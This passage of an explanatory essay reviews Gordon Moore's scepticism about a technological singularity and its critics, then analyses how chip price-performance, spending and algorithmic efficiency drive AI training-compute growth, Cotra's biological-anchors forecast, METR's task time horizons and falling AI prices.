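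IEEE Spectrum also asked scientists and technologists for short opinions, published in *The Singularity* (2008). Moore called himself a sceptic. He did not believe a singularity was likely, "at least for a long time", though he did not know why he felt that way. He said that evolution had given humans much more than intellectual capability, such as the ability to manipulate their fingers and other parts of the body. He did not see how machines would close that overall gap and reach that level of complexity, even if people made them "intellectually more capable than humans".

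"A long time" seems to have meant at least several generations. A blogger who summarized the issue in *The Singularity* (2008) reported that only three respondents expected a singularity within 70 years: John Casti, Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman. The magazine's classifications were not always reliable. Bostrom complained that its chart of well-known thinkers listed him as expecting a singularity within 30 years, even though it quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance by 2033.

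Later accounts have made Moore's position stronger and more elaborate than it was. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student summary from Stanford University, says Moore argued that a singularity is unlikely "ever" to occur, then adds that intelligence is not one-dimensional. Moore's answer contains neither claim. In his answer, he also didn't raise the objection he was best qualified to make, that chip progress would run into physical limits, although he had been lecturing engineers on those limits for years.

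Moore said little else about machine intelligence. In 2015 he told The New York Times that it was developing "in a whole bunch of increments", which fits his doubts about a sudden break. He does not appear to have made any public statement about AI safety or governance. Shortly before he retired from Intel, he told The New York Times, speaking about technology in general, that he "wouldn't say anything keeps me up at night worrying". The remark, excerpted in Linux Today's *Five Questions for Gordon E. Moore*, does not show how he would have judged the risks of advanced AI.

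### Whether a singularity needs hands

Moore's answer is weak as a reply to Vinge. He was willing to suppose that machines might surpass people intellectually, which is all Vinge's definition requires. Good's intelligence explosion also depends on skill at designing machines, which a computer could have without physical dexterity. Moore's point would count against a singularity only if physical ability limited how fast machines can improve themselves.

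There is a reasonable case that it would, and much of it comes from Moore's own industry. A better chip design is of no use until a factory has made the chip, and production turns up problems that nobody foresaw, as Intel found with its larger CCD memories. A superhuman designer would still have to build equipment, run experiments and wait for the results. People could do the physical work for it, so its lack of hands would not stop progress, but each round of improvement could still take months or years. That would rule out Zorpette's version of the singularity, with new generations every few days, but not Vinge's. The case is much weaker for software, because a program that finds a better training method can test it on computers that already exist.

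In the same issue, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave bodies a larger role. His work on robotic insects had persuaded him that AI systems should be coupled to bodies. He listed four abilities that any truly general AI would need, including the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Because he treated dexterity as part of general intelligence, he did not have to explain why a machine already cleverer than people would need it. Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent gradually over a long period, not in a single event, and thought human-like AI would probably not arrive before 2030.

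Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a company that modelled the brain's cortex, expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, but disputed that their intelligence would then run away. He argued that exponential growth needs exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, and that intelligence depends on experience and training as well as on brain size or algorithms. This is a better objection than Moore's because it applies to the step that Good's argument relies on. However, it leaves open when the limit would take effect, and chips improved for decades largely by using less material and energy for each operation. A writer for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, adds that computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence. That is a fair reason not to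 treat every exponential as an explosion, but over most of that period people did the designing, and Good's argument is about what happens when machines take over that work.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, attacked the extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He pointed out that even the chip industry, which planned around Moore's law, worried openly about physical limits. Believers in the singularity extended the curve indefinitely and applied it to biology and the study of the mind, where no such plan existed. Cheap hardware did not arrive by the date Kurzweil predicted, which supports Nordmann's criticism. Nordmann also denied that technology as a whole was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and he thought his own lifetime had brought less change. But Vinge's argument depends on rapid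 progress only in computing, so it could still hold even if Nordmann was right about other technologies.

In his essay for the issue, Vinge conceded that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment". He still stood by 2030, barring catastrophe, and called better hardware an enabling trend that would continue as long as programmers found uses for it. In a later video, which io9's *Moore's Law Won't Create The Singularity On Its Own* describes, he said that Moore's law alone would not produce superhuman intelligence in a reasonable time.

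Even within Intel, experts in chips disagreed about whether machines could match human intelligence. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* announced Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, as a speaker. The headline of HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) gave his view that machines could ultimately do so. Moore and Rattner both knew where chips were going, but they differed over what a sufficiently powerful computer would be able to do, and making chips gave neither of them special knowledge of that.

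Robots have since begun to close the gap that Moore described, though he had not seen how they would. Manufacturers have tried using humanoid robots to move parts in factories, and engineers use general-purpose language models to plan robots' tasks. The factory trials involve far fewer movements than a person's hands can make. Moore was right that physical skill would be hard to match, and machines have progressed faster at intellectual work than at manual work.

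AI research is a more direct test, because it shows whether machines can contribute to their own improvement without physical skill. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research. This work does not require dexterity, so the lack of it has not kept machines out of the process that Good described. But people still direct much of the research, and the chips it depends on come from factories that take years to build.

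## What chip progress contributes to AI forecasts now

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a fixed sum, such as $1,000, would buy a brain's worth of computing, so their forecasts depended almost entirely on cheaper chips. But AI developers spend several times as much on their largest models each year, and forecasters now track training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Chip progress is one of several reasons it grows.

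### The sources of growth

Forecasters multiply yearly growth factors, where "5x a year" means that a quantity becomes five times as large:

growth in training compute ≈ growth in spending per training run × growth in price-performance

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of ability. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer can reach the same level with a third of the computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation that older methods would have needed to reach that level.

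Training compute once grew at about the pace of Moore's law. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the first rate gives 64-fold growth and the second about a million-fold. Training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI.

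Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips 1.49x. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute has grown 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become 1.4x longer each year. A longer run costs more because it occupies the chips for longer, so this 1.4x is part of the 3.5x and leaves 2.5x for larger and more expensive sets of chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency, though it mentions a newer estimate of 6x.

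| Source of growth | Growth a year | Doublings a year | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better price-performance | 1.49x | 0.58 | 15% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4x | 0.49 | 12% |
| More spending on chips | 2.5x | 1.32 | 33% |
| Better algorithms | 3x | 1.58 | 40% |
| Effective compute | 15.6x | 3.97 | 100% |

Better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the doublings in training compute (0.58 of 2.38 a year) and 15 percent of those in effective compute. Without it, developers would have to raise spending by about 5x a year instead of 3.5x to increase training compute at the same rate. If a leading training run costs $100 million today, its equivalent in four years would cost $15 billion at these rates. Without chip improvements, it would cost about $74 billion.

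Estimates of how much chips contribute to the growth in training compute are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in price-performance is 36 to 66 percent a year, which puts chips' share between a fifth and a third. Genewein and colleagues leave out longer training runs and multiply factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They get about 11x, round it down to 10x, and warn that the errors in the three factors compound.

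### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this kind of calculation in a draft report, which the interview podcast AXRP (2021) described as a probabilistic model of when "transformative" AI would arrive. Like Moravec, she asked how fast such a system would have to run, but she also asked how much compute it would take to train.

Nobody knew the answer, so Cotra used several guesses, which she called biological anchors. For some, she started from the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much training a network of that size would need. Those estimates depended on whether the system had to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years. For another, she counted all the computation in animals' brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10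 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

She then projected how much compute developers could afford, based on growth in spending, falling hardware prices and better algorithms. The largest model of the time, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. In her projection, affordable compute was most likely to reach the required amount around the 2050s. In 2022 she brought her own estimate forward to 2040.

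Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later data, drawing on John Crox's review of a similar model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She assumed about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent. Over ten years, that is the difference between 14-fold and 59,000-fold growth. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

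Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years. It halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test, and she expected less progress across a broad range of abilities. Progress on the hardest tasks turned out to be faster, because there was more left to improve.

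The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Ajeya Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite requirement becomes affordable, even one based on the whole of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that the model was still useful for calculating when that would happen. Nostalgebraist was right that the result depended on one or two numbers, but the model's error did not come from its estimate of hardware prices.

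Cotra's forecast of the 2050s now looks much too late. Her model assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and translated 500,000 lines of software into another programming language in under two weeks. Her date could still prove right, because nobody has yet built AI that has changed the world as much as her definition requires.

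Cotra has since underestimated progress over much shorter periods. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released since her prediction had already reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. By November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a work week, close to her 80th percentile.

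### What the slowdown means for AI

AI chips have so far improved faster than Moore's law. Doubling every two years means growing 41 percent a year, while Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which over nine years is also growth of about 49 percent a year.

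Transistors are hardly getting cheaper, so specialised designs must account for part of this gain. Epoch AI's measure adjusts for the number of digits in each operation, so a chip does not score higher just for doing less precise arithmetic.

The recent figure covers only three years, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year, which only matches Moore's law. Much of the price of an Nvidia chip is profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Competition could lower Nvidia's prices, but shrinking profit margins can improve price-performance only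 up to a limit.

People who think AI can keep advancing quickly despite the slowdown also point to software. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI task by at least 4x a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Growth in peak arithmetic speed therefore understates growth in the useful work the hardware can do.

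The opposing argument is that most growth in training compute comes from spending, which has to slow down. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it kept growing 2.5x a year, it would reach about $98 trillion in five years, close to the world economy's current annual output. Moore's projection of chip revenue had the same problem.

Physical supply also limits the growth of training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Training compute grows 5x a year, so the share of the world's new capacity used by the largest runs roughly doubles annually. At that rate, a developer whose largest run needed 1 percent of new capacity would need all of it within seven years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and the advanced packaging that joins chips together,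 rather than the processors. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes, takes about two years to build.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and that developers will reach this length around 2027. After that, lengthening runs will no longer help. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but that would require more money and put more strain on chip supply.

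If both spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.49x a year. With algorithms still improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year instead of 15.6x. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half today's pace. Algorithmic progress could slow as well, since researchers test new methods on the same chips.

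Developers have so far made up for slower transistor progress, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. The slowdown would matter more after that. Chip improvements account for a quarter of the growth in training compute while budgets grow several-fold each year, but they would account for all of it once budgets and training times levelled off. The slowdown would also affect new abilities more than existing ones, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for known tasks, while a more capable model may need far more compute than the last.

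### Other trends named after Moore's law

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. Ten years of this would cut a $3,200 bill to $100. In this scenario, AI and robots would lower prices by doing more and more of the work that makes things expensive. Altman expected wealth to shift from workers to the owners of companies and land, so he proposed taxing large companies and privately held land in the United States at 2.5 percent of their value a year and distributing the proceeds to all adult citizens.

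Altman's mechanism affects only part of a price. Robots might build a house cheaply, but land in a popular city would be just as scarce. Most goods also have no equivalent of fitting more transistors onto the same piece of silicon.

People also use the name for a trend that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

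P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon". It measures the difficulty of the tasks and does not tell how long the AI works on them.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) first reported the trend, finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. An update by METR (2026) found much the same rate since 2019, but a doubling time of only 131 days since 2023. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the doubling time in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), at roughly 3.6 months. Yearly growth has thus risen from about 3x to about 10x.

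The speed-up doesn't seem to be just an artifact of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error in those times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

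The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with results that software can mostly score, whereas real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unclear goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to equate a one-week horizon with a week of an employee's work. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

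Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes to METR's trend, as Moore did for his own in 1975. More compute and better training methods presumably drive it, but without knowing how much each contributes, it is harder to tell when the rate will change.

The price of AI output has fallen faster than the price of computing ever did. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that price has fallen by a factor of 13 each year, halving about every 3.2 months. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question, over 700 times less.

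How quickly the price of an AI ability falls depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of a given score falls 75x a year at first, but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Cheaper hardware explains little of the fall in AI prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5x to 10x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites its estimates that, for models anyone can download, hardware contributed about 1.3x a year and algorithms about 3x, which multiply to roughly 4x. The remaining threefold drop in Roodman's figure must have other causes, perhaps competition, or developers spending more on training so that a smaller model can do the same job. Nils Lehr,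 a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that AI companies may also be selling below cost because investors cover their losses. If so, some of the fall in prices could reverse when investors want a profit.
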